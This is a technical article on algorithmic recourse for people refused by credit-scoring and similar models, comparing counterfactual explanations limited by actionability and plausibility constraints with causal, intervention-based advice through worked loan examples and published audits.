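# Recourse without a causal model: how far actionability and plausibility can replace causal structure

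## Recourse, counterfactual explanations and what a causal model would add

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what someone turned down by a predictive model can change to get a favourable decision on a second attempt. A predictive model is a program that takes recorded facts about a person, called features, and returns a decision or a score. Banks use such models to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort applications, and hospitals to judge whether a patient should have an operation.

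Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, describe a 28-year-old software engineer whose bank refuses her a mortgage. She wants to know why the bank refused her and what she can do to get the loan later. A description of a similar applicant who would have got the loan answers the first question. It answers the second only if she can acquire that applicant's characteristics and the steps she takes would really produce them. Karimi and colleagues reviewed more than fifty technical papers and found that the vast majority provide this kind of description.

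### The nearest profile that the model accepts

Such a description is a counterfactual explanation, meaning a changed version of a person's feature values that the model would accept, usually the nearest one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea in this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have had the loan with an income of £45,000. Under their definition, the statement holds only if all the other variables remain constant, a condition that is important for everything that follows.

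Finding the nearest accepted profile is an optimisation problem. Write x for the person's present profile, x′ for a candidate profile, f for the model and y′ for the output the person wants. Wachter and colleagues solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a candidate whose output misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the person's current feature values. In practice, the procedure solves for x′, raises the weight λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. This reverses training by adjusting the data point while the model's weights stay fixed, so the same software can do both.

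For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features k, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between people's values of feature k and the median value. A feature that varies widely across the population is therefore cheap to change. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to communicate. Once a designer offers the result as advice, the distance doubles as a cost, that is, a number for the effort that the change demands.

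These formulas do not describe how one feature affects another. Wachter and colleagues state that their approach "does not rely on knowledge of the causal structure of the world", and they concede that this means naively assuming that the variables are independent. They argue that the assumption is sensible when a person uses an explanation to check her file for mistakes, because a mistake in one entry can be treated as independent of the others. Their weightier reason is that the alternative is difficult. In a model of diabetes risk, for example, the data holder would have to work out how number of pregnancies, age and body mass index depend on each other, and then explain the result to a lay audience. Wachter and colleagues wanted to show "how far you can go with minimal assumptions".

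This approach appealed to designers because it requires only a trained model and a distance measure. They do not have to explain the internal workings of a network with millions of parameters to a customer, or give away trade secrets. It was also legally attractive. Lawyers were then arguing over whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued that short statements like the one about the £45,000 income could meet and even exceed what the law required. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) describe this formulation as still very popular and widely used in practice, and add that the causal models that would improve on it are often unknown.

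The founding paper on counterfactual explanations already shows the problem with using them as advice. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They asked what would have to differ for each student to have an average predicted grade. With an ordinary squared distance, the search gave one student a race code of −0.3, although the data allow only 0 for white and 1 for black. After they restricted race to 0 or 1, it gave another student a grade average of 8.4, about twice the top of the usual American scale. The weighted distance removed the odd grade averages, but the results for the two black students still required them to be white. These results are valuable as explanations because they expose the model's dependence on race, but they are useless as advice.

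### Actionability and plausibility

Nobody has a grade average of 8.4, and nobody can take the step of changing race. Designers handle these two faults with separate requirements.

Actionability requires that advice include only changes the person can make, and it is written as limits on the features. In *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026) use these limits to define a set A(x) of profiles open to a person who starts at x. Some features are immutable and must keep their present value, and others, such as age, can move in only one direction. The survey by Karimi and colleagues also separates features that a person can change directly, such as her bank balance, from those that she can't but that may change as a result of her other actions. Her credit score, for example, may change if she pays her debts regularly.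 Her birthplace is immutable. Limits can also make one feature depend on another, as in the survey's example of a person who cannot apply for credit while on a temporary visa.

Plausibility is the requirement that the changed profile look like real data, usually that of accepted people. For Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, this means that refused applicants who follow the advice should end up with credit profiles genuinely similar to those of people who have repaid their loans. The survey sorts the many versions of the requirement into three kinds:

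- Domain consistency asks only that each value lie in the admissible range for its feature, which is enough to rule out the race code of −0.3.
- Density consistency asks that the whole profile lie in a region where real people are common.
- Prototype consistency asks that the profile belong to an actual person in the data, or lie close to a typical example.

Let h be the model's decision, with 1 for acceptance, and let P be the set of plausible profiles. With both requirements in place, the search becomes

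minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = 1, x′ ∈ A(x) and x′ ∈ P

Sabu and colleagues treat actionability as a requirement and plausibility as a desirable extra. They discard any profile outside A(x) as infeasible, but leave plausibility out of their definition of recourse.

A profile can meet one requirement and fail the other. The survey gives the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who cannot get a United States visa to attend a conference. A profile identical to his except for the birthplace is plausible, because students from other countries with the same field of study and academic record do get visas, but he cannot change his birthplace. Conversely, suppose an applicant on a low salary borrows a large sum from relatives and pays it into her account before she reapplies. She can do this, and a list of permitted changes that lets bank balances rise would allow it. But hardly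 any past borrowers had such a low salary and such a large balance, so the model's score for her is based on almost no data.

A(x) depends on how the new profile differs from the old one, in most methods feature by feature, and P depends only on the new profile. Neither constraint accounts for what else changes when a person acts. Altmeyer and colleagues call their own limits on single features a simplification, because a higher age may come with more completed education.

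### Causal models and interventions

A causal model records how features affect one another. The recourse literature uses structural causal models, which have one equation for each recorded feature. The equation gives the feature's value from the features that directly affect it and a noise term, which stands for all relevant factors that were not recorded. The model also includes a probability distribution over the noise terms. Savings, for instance, might depend on salary and on a noise term that covers thrift, family help and luck. The causal graph leaves out the equations and keeps the arrows that show direct effects, such as the one from salary to savings.

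An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a feature X to the value x by acting on it. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines it as replacing the model's equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. This differs from observing that X has the value x. Many people with large savings also have high salaries, so a stranger's large savings are evidence about her salary. But if she borrows money to increase her savings, her salary does not change. If her salary rose instead, her savings would probably rise too. This is a downstream effect, a change in other features caused by the feature a person acts on.

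The clause about all other variables remaining constant expresses the independent-features assumption, which holds that a person can change each feature without changing any other. The literature uses the phrase "independently manipulable features". *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) attributes the assumption to both counterfactual explanations and distance-based recourse, and observes that real settings typically violate it. The corresponding causal graph has an arrow from every feature to the decision and none between features. According to *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), most earlier work on recourse took this assumption for granted.

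*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example of how assuming that features are independent can lead to wrong advice. A lender grants a cash loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 is refused because the gap is only 0.5. If the features were independent, raising income by 0.5 would be enough. But people who earn more also tend to spend more. Suppose each extra unit of income brings α extra units of spending. The gap then widens by only 1 − α for each extra unit earned, so the applicant needs a rise of 0.5/(1 − α), and no rise is enough if α is 1 or more.

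### Predicting what one person's action does

Given a causal model, a standard method can compute how an action would change a particular person's features. Pearl calls its three steps abduction, action and prediction. One first infers the person's noise terms from her recorded features, then imposes the action on the model, and finally recomputes the other features with the noise terms held fixed.

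If α is 0.5, the applicant's income of 1 accounts for spending of 0.5, which is exactly what she spends, so her noise term for spending is zero. (Someone with the same income who spent 0.8 would have a noise term of 0.3, which would stay the same when income changed.) Imposing the advice sets her income to 1.5 and leaves the spending equation unchanged. Her spending rises to 0.75, which leaves a gap of 0.75, and the lender refuses again. The advice described a profile with income 1.5 and spending 0.5, but acting on it raises spending to 0.75. The advice is therefore valid, meaning that the model gives the favourable decision, if one checks the profile it described, but not if one checks the profile that results from the action.

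The first step can change the answer, as Pearl (2019) shows in *Sufficient Causes* with a fire that needs both oxygen and a lit match, each present with probability one half. Across all situations, lighting a match produces a fire half of the time. Given that there is no fire, the probability that lighting a match would produce one falls to one third, because the absence of fire makes oxygen less likely. If the oxygen and the match are always present or absent together, it falls to zero. Similarly, the average effect of a pay rise on a bank's customers may be a poor guide to its effect on a refused applicant, since her record already reveals something about her circumstances.

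Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, built the three steps into the search for advice. Their method looks for the action that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest profile, and tests the model on the profile that the action would produce. Actionability and plausibility remain as constraints, but they no longer have to substitute for causal knowledge. The method can determine a person's noise terms exactly only under strong conditions. The full equations must be known and solvable for the noise terms, and there must be no hidden common cause, meaning an unrecorded factor that affects two recorded features. Plečko and colleagues question a further premise, that the noise terms stay the same until the second decision. A student who retakes a failed exam two weeks later has the same ability, but perhaps not the same sleep or stress.

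Few designers can meet these conditions, and more data of the same kind may not help. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant for whom the data fit two causal graphs, one in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. A plausibility requirement learned from those data would be the same whichever graph is correct, although the right advice differs.

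Designers therefore often use actionability and plausibility as stand-ins for a causal model they do not have. If no causal relations exist between the features, nothing is lost, because the causal and non-causal versions of the problem are then equivalent, as *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) points out. Karimi and colleagues proved that a weaker condition is enough for a given piece of advice. Following the advice produces the promised profile in general if and only if the features the person changes have no downstream effects on other features. Salary, debt and education rarely meet this condition. When features do affect one another, when does advice based on the two stand-ins match advice based on a causal model?

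## A loan applicant whose savings depend on salary: what is lost without a causal model

In the paper that introduced the causal search for advice, Karimi and colleagues describe a loan applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in savings. The lender's model adds her salary to five times her savings and grants the loan if the total reaches $225,000. Her total is $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000, so she is $25,000 short.

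Suppose each feature can change on its own. An extra dollar of salary adds one dollar to the total, so she needs $25,000 more salary. An extra dollar of savings adds five, so she needs $5,000 more savings. The non-causal advice would be to reapply with a salary of $100,000, a rise of a third, or with savings of $30,000, a rise of a fifth.

In the example, however, people who are looking for a home save 30% of their salary. The causal model has the equation

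savings = 0.3 × salary + U

where U is the noise term. A pay rise now brings extra savings with it, and $10,000 more salary turns out to be enough.

### The three steps for a pay rise of $10,000

The first step, abduction, recovers her noise term. Thirty per cent of her $75,000 salary is $22,500, but she has $25,000 in savings, so her noise term is $2,500. The action sets her salary to $85,000 and leaves the savings equation and her noise term unchanged. Prediction then gives savings of 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000. Her new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, exactly the threshold.

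When the noise term is additive, as it is here, it cancels out, so the new value of a feature that nobody acts on is its old value plus the change in what its causes contribute. The applicant's new savings are 25,000 + (25,500 − 22,500) = $28,000. A thriftier applicant on the same salary would start with a larger balance, but the pay rise would add the same $3,000.

If she instead follows the non-causal advice to raise her salary to $100,000, her savings rise to $32,500 and her total reaches $262,500. She gets the loan, but $15,000 of the $25,000 pay rise was unnecessary.

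The advice about savings does not have this fault. If she borrows $5,000 from her family, her salary stays the same, and she ends up with the promised profile and a total of exactly $225,000. Here the non-causal method misses only the alternative of a modest pay rise.

Whether that alternative is better depends on how one measures the size of a change. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the range of the feature in their simulated data, which makes the extra $5,000 of savings about twice as large a change as the extra $10,000 of salary, though it is half as large in dollars. The applicant may also be unable to get a pay rise, in which case the causal and non-causal methods both recommend saving $5,000 more. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, point out that a feature that influences many others may be especially hard to change.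 The causal method may then recommend an action that she cannot take.

The example also leaves out time. Someone who put aside 30% of a $75,000 salary every year would save the missing $5,000 in under three months without changing anything. The equation makes sense only as a snapshot in which people with higher salaries hold proportionally larger balances.

### When spending rises with income

Ignoring the effect of salary on savings only wasted some of the salary applicant's effort, because extra savings count in her favour. In the cash-loan example from Plečko and colleagues, the downstream effect counts against the applicant. Her income is 1 and her spending is 0.5, and she needs her income to exceed her spending by 1. Non-causal advice tells her to earn 0.5 more.

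Suppose that α, the share of extra income that people spend, is 0.6. If she follows the advice, her income rises to 1.5 and her spending to 0.8. The gap is 0.7, so the lender refuses her again. She needs a rise of 0.5/(1 − 0.6) = 1.25, two and a half times the advised rise. With an income of 2.25, she spends 1.25, and the gap is 1.

The required rise grows quickly as α approaches 1. At α = 0.9 it is 5, ten times the non-causal figure. At α = 1 the gap stays at 0.5 however much she earns. Above 1, every extra unit of income widens the gap, so she would need a lower income to close it, and the non-causal advice to raise her income points in the wrong direction.

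This error is worse for the applicant than the error about savings. She has raised her income by half because someone told her this would be enough, and she still does not have the loan.

Karimi and colleagues give a similar warning about a farming team that wants a higher yield from its rice paddy. The team can choose where to put the paddy, and a model might predict a higher yield on higher ground. But each 100 metres of elevation lowers the temperature by about 1°C, and the colder air may cancel the benefit. The example includes no formula for yield, so it shows only that such a failure is possible.

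### A rule for linear scores

Both loan examples follow the same rule. Let the score be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let feature 2 depend on feature 1 through x₂ = b·x₁ + U. If a person raises feature 1 by δ, feature 2 rises by b·δ, and the score changes by

(w₁ + b·w₂) · δ

A non-causal calculation includes only w₁, which is 1 in both examples. For the salary applicant, w₂ is 5 and b is 0.3, so each extra dollar of salary actually adds 2.5 to the score. For the cash loan, w₂ is −1 and b is 0.6, so each extra unit of income adds only 0.4.

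Let s be the amount by which the person falls short of the threshold. Non-causal advice tells her to raise feature 1 by s/w₁, while the rise she needs is s/(w₁ + b·w₂), provided that the sum in brackets is positive. If w₁ is positive, there are four cases:

| Downstream term b·w₂ | Result of following the non-causal advice | Rise in feature 1 that she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Acceptance, with wasted effort | Smaller than advised |
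| Zero | Acceptance, exactly at the threshold | As advised |
| Negative, but smaller in size than w₁ | Refusal | Larger than advised |
| Negative, and at least as large as w₁ | Refusal | No rise is enough |

Whether the downstream effect helps the applicant depends on the sign of the product b·w₂, not just the sign of b. If a higher salary reduces debt and the model penalises debt, b and w₂ are both negative, so their product is positive and the effect helps the applicant.

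This makes the problem somewhat easier for a designer, who knows w₂ from the model. She may not know b, but she often knows its sign, since few people would doubt that higher earners tend to save more. If b·w₂ is positive, she can tell an applicant to raise feature 1 by s/w₁ and be confident that this will work, though she can't say how much of the effort is unnecessary. If b·w₂ is negative, she needs the size of b to tell whether a larger rise would work or whether none would. She also needs sizes when one action has several downstream effects that move the score in opposite directions, as when a pay rise increases both savings and spending.

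A non-causal method can also overlook an action. Suppose the lender ignored salary and required only savings of $28,000. The weight on salary would be zero, so a search that treats the features as independent would never suggest a pay rise, even though a salary increase of $10,000 would raise the applicant's savings to the required level.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the general form for any number of features. They collect a person's actions in a vector a, with one entry per feature, and the causal effects in a matrix G. Row i of G records how much every feature changes, directly and through intermediate features, for each unit of action on feature i. The actions change the features by Gᵀa, and the new score is

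wᵀ(x + Gᵀa)

In the salary example, the row of G for salary is (1, 0.3) and the row for savings is (0, 1). Multiplying G by the weights (1, 5) gives the full value of acting to raise each by a dollar, which is 2.5 for salary and 5 for savings. If no feature affected another, G would be the identity matrix and these values would equal the weights.

G also changes how a person should divide her effort. Avasarala and colleagues choose the action that maximizes the score minus a penalty that grows with the square of the effort. If a dollar of change carried the same penalty for salary and savings, the best plan under their formula would put twice as much effort into savings as into salary, while a plan based on the weights alone would put in five times as much.

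Avasarala and colleagues ran simulations on a loan dataset with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. In one set of runs, they ruled out direct action on savings in the loan data and on the credit limit in the Taiwanese data. Both features still changed substantially because the simulated people acted on features further up the causal graph. The researchers assumed the graph and estimated the strength of each arrow by regression, so these changes follow from their model and are not observations of what borrowers do.

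For a nonlinear model, the rule holds for small changes, with the local slopes of the model and of the causal equation in place of w₁, w₂ and b. These slopes can differ between applicants, so leaving out the causal equation may waste one applicant's effort and lead to another's refusal.

### When a person reaches the promised profile

The score rule shows whether the applicant gets the loan. According to the theorem of Karimi and colleagues, whether she also reaches the promised profile depends on whether the features she changes affect the features she leaves alone. The theorem also holds for non-linear equations.

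The proof uses the shortcut from the savings calculation. A feature she acts on takes the value she gives it, and any other feature takes its old value plus the change in what its causes contribute. That other feature stays the same if she changes nothing upstream of it. Otherwise, its causes will usually change and it will change with them, so her resulting profile differs from the one she was promised. The theorem excludes equations with flat stretches. For instance, if savings depended only on salary band, a small rise within the band would leave them unchanged.

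It follows that non-causal advice always works if no feature affects any other. Karimi and colleagues consider this case trivial because designers rarely choose features that are unrelated to each other.

The result also applies to advice that covers both a cause and its effect. Suppose the applicant is advised to reach a salary of $80,000 and savings of $29,000, which together give exactly $225,000. If she fixes both values, she reaches the promised profile even though salary affects savings. But people seldom act this way. She is more likely to accept a raise of $5,000, borrow $4,000 from her family and go on saving as before. She then saves another $1,500 from the raise, which brings her savings to $30,500. Karimi and colleagues call this an additive intervention, because it adds to the existing causal relation instead of replacing it. Sometimes no other kind is possible. An insulin injection,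 for example, adds to a patient's blood insulin but cannot switch off the body's regulation of it.

An applicant can miss the promised profile and still be accepted. The applicant who raises her salary to $100,000 ends up with savings of $32,500 instead of the promised $25,000, and the lender accepts her. An applicant is refused only if the unplanned changes lower her score by more than the promised profile's margin above the acceptance threshold. The nearest accepted profile usually has almost no margin, because the search stops as soon as the model accepts, so even a small downstream effect in the wrong direction can lead to refusal.

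A designer who knows nothing about the causal equations can't rule out such an effect. To guarantee acceptance, she would have to restrict advice to features that affect no others. In the salary example this leaves only savings, and Karimi and colleagues object that this restriction would needlessly keep the applicant from looking for a second job or better-paid work. She would also need causal knowledge to identify the features that have no downstream effects.

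### Holding the affected features fixed

Non-causal advice can also work if the person makes the recommended change and actively keeps everything else as it was. The applicant for the cash loan could earn 0.5 more and keep her spending from rising. The gap would then be exactly 1, as predicted.

With α at 0.6, she has to forgo 0.3 units of spending that would normally come with the higher income, which takes effort that the usual cost measures leave out. A distance between the old and new profiles does not include this effort, because her recorded spending has not changed. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* leaves open whether, and how much, keeping an affected feature constant should add to the cost. Its experiments exclude non-causal methods partly for this reason.

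Keeping a feature constant while changing something that affects it can take much more work. The farming team could keep the temperature steady on higher ground by building a climate-controlled greenhouse, but that is a far bigger project than moving a paddy. Other features are beyond a person's control. For example, a borrower cannot choose to keep her credit score the same while she pays off her debts.

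To keep her savings at $25,000 while her salary rises to $100,000, the applicant would have to get rid of the extra $7,500 in savings that her pay rise brings, even though that money would help her get the loan.

### Searching over actions

The causal search of Karimi and colleagues avoids these problems, because it looks for the cheapest action and not for the nearest profile. Let a be an action, such as setting salary to $85,000, and let x(a) be the profile that the three steps predict for the person who takes it. With h for the model's decision and P for the set of plausible profiles, as before, the search is

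minimise cost(a) subject to h(x(a)) = 1, a ∈ F and x(a) ∈ P

where F is the set of actions open to her. They call the solution a minimal intervention. In the salary example it is the pay rise of $10,000.

The cost now covers only what the person does. The applicant's new profile differs from her old one by $10,000 in salary and $3,000 in savings, but the formula counts only the $10,000. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) likewise describes the cost of an action as depending on changes to causes, not to their effects. An action that would be too weak if the features were independent may therefore succeed at no extra cost.

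Karimi and colleagues also proved that a minimal intervention never costs more than non-causal advice, provided that the advised action meets the constraints and actually leads to acceptance. The advised action is then one of the options in the search, and the minimal intervention is the option with the lowest cost. The proof does not apply to the cash loan, where the non-causal advice is to earn 0.5 more. This has a lower cost than the rise of 1.25 that the applicant needs, but it does not lead to acceptance.

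Minimal interventions also leave little room for error. The pay rise of $10,000 brings the applicant exactly to the threshold. If an unexpected bill leaves her savings $100 lower when she reapplies, her total is $224,500 and the lender refuses. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* proves that, under mild conditions on the cost function, the permitted actions and the equations, the minimum-cost action fails for some person whose features differ from the applicant's by an arbitrarily small amount.

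An error in the causal model can have the same result. If the applicant saves only 20% of her extra salary, the rise of $10,000 brings her total to $220,000. The non-causal rise of $25,000 would succeed even if she saved none of it, so the extra $15,000 protects her against a mistake about b. Non-causal advice has no such advantage in the cash-loan example, because there it assumes the most favourable case, in which none of the extra income is spent.

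### A first test on credit data

Karimi and colleagues used four features from a real German credit dataset to see how much people might save. They treated gender as fixed and let age only increase. Applicants could change the amount of credit, but could not act directly on the repayment period. In the assumed causal graph, gender and age affect the amount of credit, which affects the repayment period. They fitted an equation for each relation by linear regression.

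The model classed a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The non-causal method recommended that he wait six years. The minimal intervention was to reapply after one year for $800 less, and the fitted equations predicted that the smaller loan would shorten his repayment period to 22 months. The measured effort was 42% lower than for the six-year wait.

The shorter repayment period must have made the difference. The non-causal method could also have recommended waiting a year and borrowing $800 less, but it would have assumed a repayment period of 24 months. If the model had accepted that profile, the search would have chosen it over the six-year wait, because it required less change overall.

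The 42% reduction depends heavily on the cost measure, which again divides each change by the feature's range. This measure counts borrowing $800 less as much as waiting about two and a half years, but an applicant who needed the full amount might well prefer to wait.

Karimi and colleagues repeated the comparison for 50 people the model had turned down. On average, the non-causal advice required 39% (± 24%) more effort than the minimal intervention when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% (± 8%) more when it was a decision tree.

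This early demonstration assumes that the fitted equations are true. The regression on age, for instance, compares older and younger borrowers at one point in time, and a man who waits six years may not resemble today's older borrowers. Karimi and colleagues used the same equations to choose the minimal interventions and to predict their results, so an error in the equations would not have shown up. Their theorem also implies that the minimal intervention could not have required more effort than the non-causal advice wherever that advice worked. The percentages therefore estimate the size of the advantage if the causal model is right, for four features and one way of measuring effort. They do not measure how many of the 50 would have followed the non-causal advice and been refused again.

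## Credit scoring with lists of permitted changes: actionability as the stand-in

Few lenders have the equations the causal search needs, but any lender can list the features an applicant can change. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) uses such lists in a method for credit scoring. Karimi and colleagues describe it as the first attempt to turn counterfactual explanations into recommended actions.

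### The action set and the search

The method works for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and accept anyone whose total reaches a threshold. For each person, the designer defines an action set A(x), which here contains changes rather than the finished profiles it contained earlier. A change a gives the amount aⱼ by which each feature j moves. This amount must be zero for a fixed feature and can't be negative for a feature that can only rise, such as level of education. The other features have upper and lower bounds, and counts, such as the number of credit cards, must stay whole numbers.

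With f for the classifier and +1 for acceptance, the search is

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

This search treats features as independent by using x + a where the causal search uses x(a). It adds the changes to the person's present values and keeps her other values fixed, so it tests validity on the promised profile.

Ustun and colleagues solve the problem as an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They define a grid of possible changes for each changeable feature and calculate the difficulty of each change in advance. The programme then picks one option per feature, which can be "no change", to minimise the total difficulty while ensuring that the weighted changes add up to at least the person's shortfall. In their experiments, a commercial solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the least difficult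 solution or prove that none existed.

That proof is a certificate that the person has no recourse. When an ordinary search for a counterfactual explanation fails, an acceptable change may still exist among those it did not check. The integer programme rules this out, even though it checks only grid points. A linear score is highest when all changeable features with positive weights are at their upper limits and all those with negative weights are at their lower limits. If the grid includes these limits, it includes the point with the highest score the person can reach, and if that score is too low, no permitted change is enough.

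The certificate that a person has no recourse depends on the bounds set for each feature. Without bounds, a single changeable feature with a non-zero weight would give everyone recourse, even if some people needed an income of a million dollars. Once the features are bounded, one fixed feature can be enough to leave some people without recourse. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose bounds, because an absurd demand then shows up as a very high cost rather than a false certificate.

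They measure cost in percentiles of the population. For audits, the cost of a change is the largest percentile shift in any one feature, so a minimum cost of 0.25 means that every route to acceptance moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. For advice, they use a logarithmic version that gives changes near the top a higher cost. A move from the 90th to the 95th percentile has over six times the cost of a move from the 50th to the 55th.

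The applicant receives a "flipset", a table of alternatives that each change a different combination of features. To build it, the programme finds the easiest change, rules out that combination of features and searches again. Ustun and colleagues proposed that lenders attach flipsets to the notices that United States law requires them to send to refused applicants.

### Three audits of credit data

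Ustun and colleagues first audited models that predicted whether credit card clients would default on their next payment, using records of 30,000 clients with 16 features each. They assumed that clients could change only their spending, their payments and their education, and that education could only rise. They trained logistic regressions with nine strengths of a penalty that pushes weights to zero. The penalty hardly affected accuracy but greatly affected recourse. Under the weakest penalties, everyone had recourse. Stronger penalties removed changeable features from the model, so fewer people had recourse, and the median cost for those who did rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The obstacle was a fixed feature that recorded whether a client had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggested replacing it with one that recorded only recent defaults, so that older defaults would eventually stop counting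 against a client.

The second audit used the Give Me Some Credit dataset, which records whether 150,000 people ran into financial distress within two years. It compared two models, one trained on a representative sample and the other on the same sample without anyone under 35. Both were set to approve 10% of applicants. Among young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second, so a lender using the second model would have demanded far larger changes from them.

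The third audit covered 1,000 German loan applicants. The model did not use gender, yet the cost of recourse still differed between men and women with the same real outcome and similar predicted risk.

These audits measured how many people had a permitted change that the model would accept, and how large that change was. They did not follow anyone who acted on the advice. By default, the percentile-based measure of difficulty also treats a one-percentile shift as equally hard in every feature, although an expert can adjust this.

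### The causal content of a list

Each limit in an action set is a causal claim. Marking age as fixed, for example, means claiming that nothing an applicant does will change it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that designers rule out impossible advice by recognising that no causal mechanism could bring the change about. The action set identifies which equations in a causal model an applicant can override, but it doesn't specify the equations themselves, so it doesn't show how her other features will change once she acts.

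Suppose a lender uses the formula

score = income (in $10,000s) + 2 × years in current job − 10

and accepts any score of 0 or above. An applicant earns $40,000 and has been in her job for two years, so her score is 4 + 4 − 10 = −2. The list permits a rise of 2 in income, which would bring her to exactly 0, and the lender advises her to earn $60,000. What happens next depends on how she does it.

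| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a promotion at once | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes a new job | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| Gets a $10,000 raise after six months | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Stays for a year on the same pay | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The promotion and the new job both follow the advice exactly. But the new job resets her years to 0 and leaves her with a worse score than the −2 she started with. To qualify, she would have to stay in it for two years or start on $100,000. If she had ignored the advice and stayed where she was, she would have qualified after one year.

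Barocas and colleagues consider an applicant judged on income and length of employment. If she moves to a better-paid job, her length of employment falls, so the recommended income may not be enough. If she waits for a raise, her length of employment increases, so a smaller raise may be enough. A list entry that allows length of employment only to increase would not prevent the error, because it would still fall when she resigned, even though the search could not recommend a decrease.

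The published lists of Ustun and colleagues contain a similar case. Their German list has separate entries for being unemployed, for having at most one year in the current job and for having at least four. One flipset gives an unemployed man an option that combines finding work with several changes to his loan and accounts. Under the weights they report, leaving unemployment adds 0.17 to his score. But a man who has just found work has been in his job for less than a year, and the model subtracts 0.20 for that. Unless his record already showed a short time in the job while he was out of work, the net effect of finding work is a loss of 0.03. Whether he would still get the loan depends on how much margin the other changes give him.

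A causal graph of the recorded features would not necessarily catch the problem either. In the salary and savings example, one feature affected another. Here, income has no effect on years in the job, but changing jobs changes both. With no arrow from income to years, the causal search would set income to 6, leave years at 2 and make the same recommendation. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation matches each real action to a single feature, and leave actions such as changing jobs to later work. The model would need to include the job change itself, with arrows to both features.

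### Other objections to highlighting a few features

Barocas and colleagues criticize any explanation that picks out a few features, including the short lists of "principal reasons" that American lenders already give. Several of their objections apply to permitted-change lists even if the causal relations are known.

One problem is how the cost of a change is measured. If a lender scales features by how much they vary in its own data, it may treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year in the job, while a competitor with different customers may treat $10,000 as equivalent. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice, and neither figure reflects how hard the change is for her. The percentile costs of Ustun and colleagues also depend on the population.

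A change can also affect parts of a person's life that the lender doesn't see. An applicant who wants a new job for its health insurance would be foolish to stay in the old one only because a lender values long employment. A higher income may be worth pursuing even if it isn't the easiest way to get the loan, because it brings other benefits.

A search for easy changes can also hide the main reason for a refusal. If the decision depended largely on race and the list marks race as fixed, the search will return changes to other features, and the applicant may conclude that the outcome was under her control.

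Some of the objections concern the model. Lenders retrain their models, so the advice may be out of date before the applicant has finished following it. A model may favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so that an applicant who overshoots the target does worse. Lenders also set interest rates, and advice that leads to an expensive loan may include nothing about how to get a cheap one.

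Barocas and colleagues also worry about the power this gives the lender, which can choose which route to show and at what interest rate. To choose well, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, which would intrude on her privacy. They call the result "paternalism in the name of autonomy". Showing her many routes, or letting her experiment with the inputs, would leave more of the choice to her but would also reveal enough about the model for someone to copy it. They propose that lenders disclose how they generate explanations, that lawmakers consider a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, and that researchers study which routes past applicants took successfully. Such studies would supply some of the missing causal information, because records of what people did and how their features changed are evidence about the effects of actions.

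### Features that change only as a result of something else

Ustun and colleagues list each feature as changeable or not. Karimi and colleagues instead use three groups: immutable features, actionable features, and mutable but non-actionable features, such as a credit score, which change only in response to other things a person does. If all features were independent, the third group would be empty, because a feature could change only if somebody acted on it directly.

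A list with two categories has no good place for the middle group. Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 650 and gives no weight to anything else. An applicant has a score of 620, and paying off $3,000 of card debt would raise it by 30 points. If the list marks the credit score as changeable, she gets the unhelpful advice to raise it by 30 points. If the list marks it as fixed, the integer programme finds that no permitted change affects the total, because her debt has no weight in the model. It then certifies that she has no recourse, although paying off the debt would get her the loan. The certificate proves only that the model rejects every permitted x + a, so another action open to her may still succeed.

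Adding a causal model doesn't solve this if the list still applies to the finished profile. The model would correctly predict that paying off the debt raises her credit score to 650, but the search would reject the new profile because a "fixed" feature had changed. Budde and colleagues find that most methods place their limits on the profile. Such methods cannot tell whether savings rise because someone sells her possessions or because she earns more. The limits have to apply to the action, as in the set F of the causal search.

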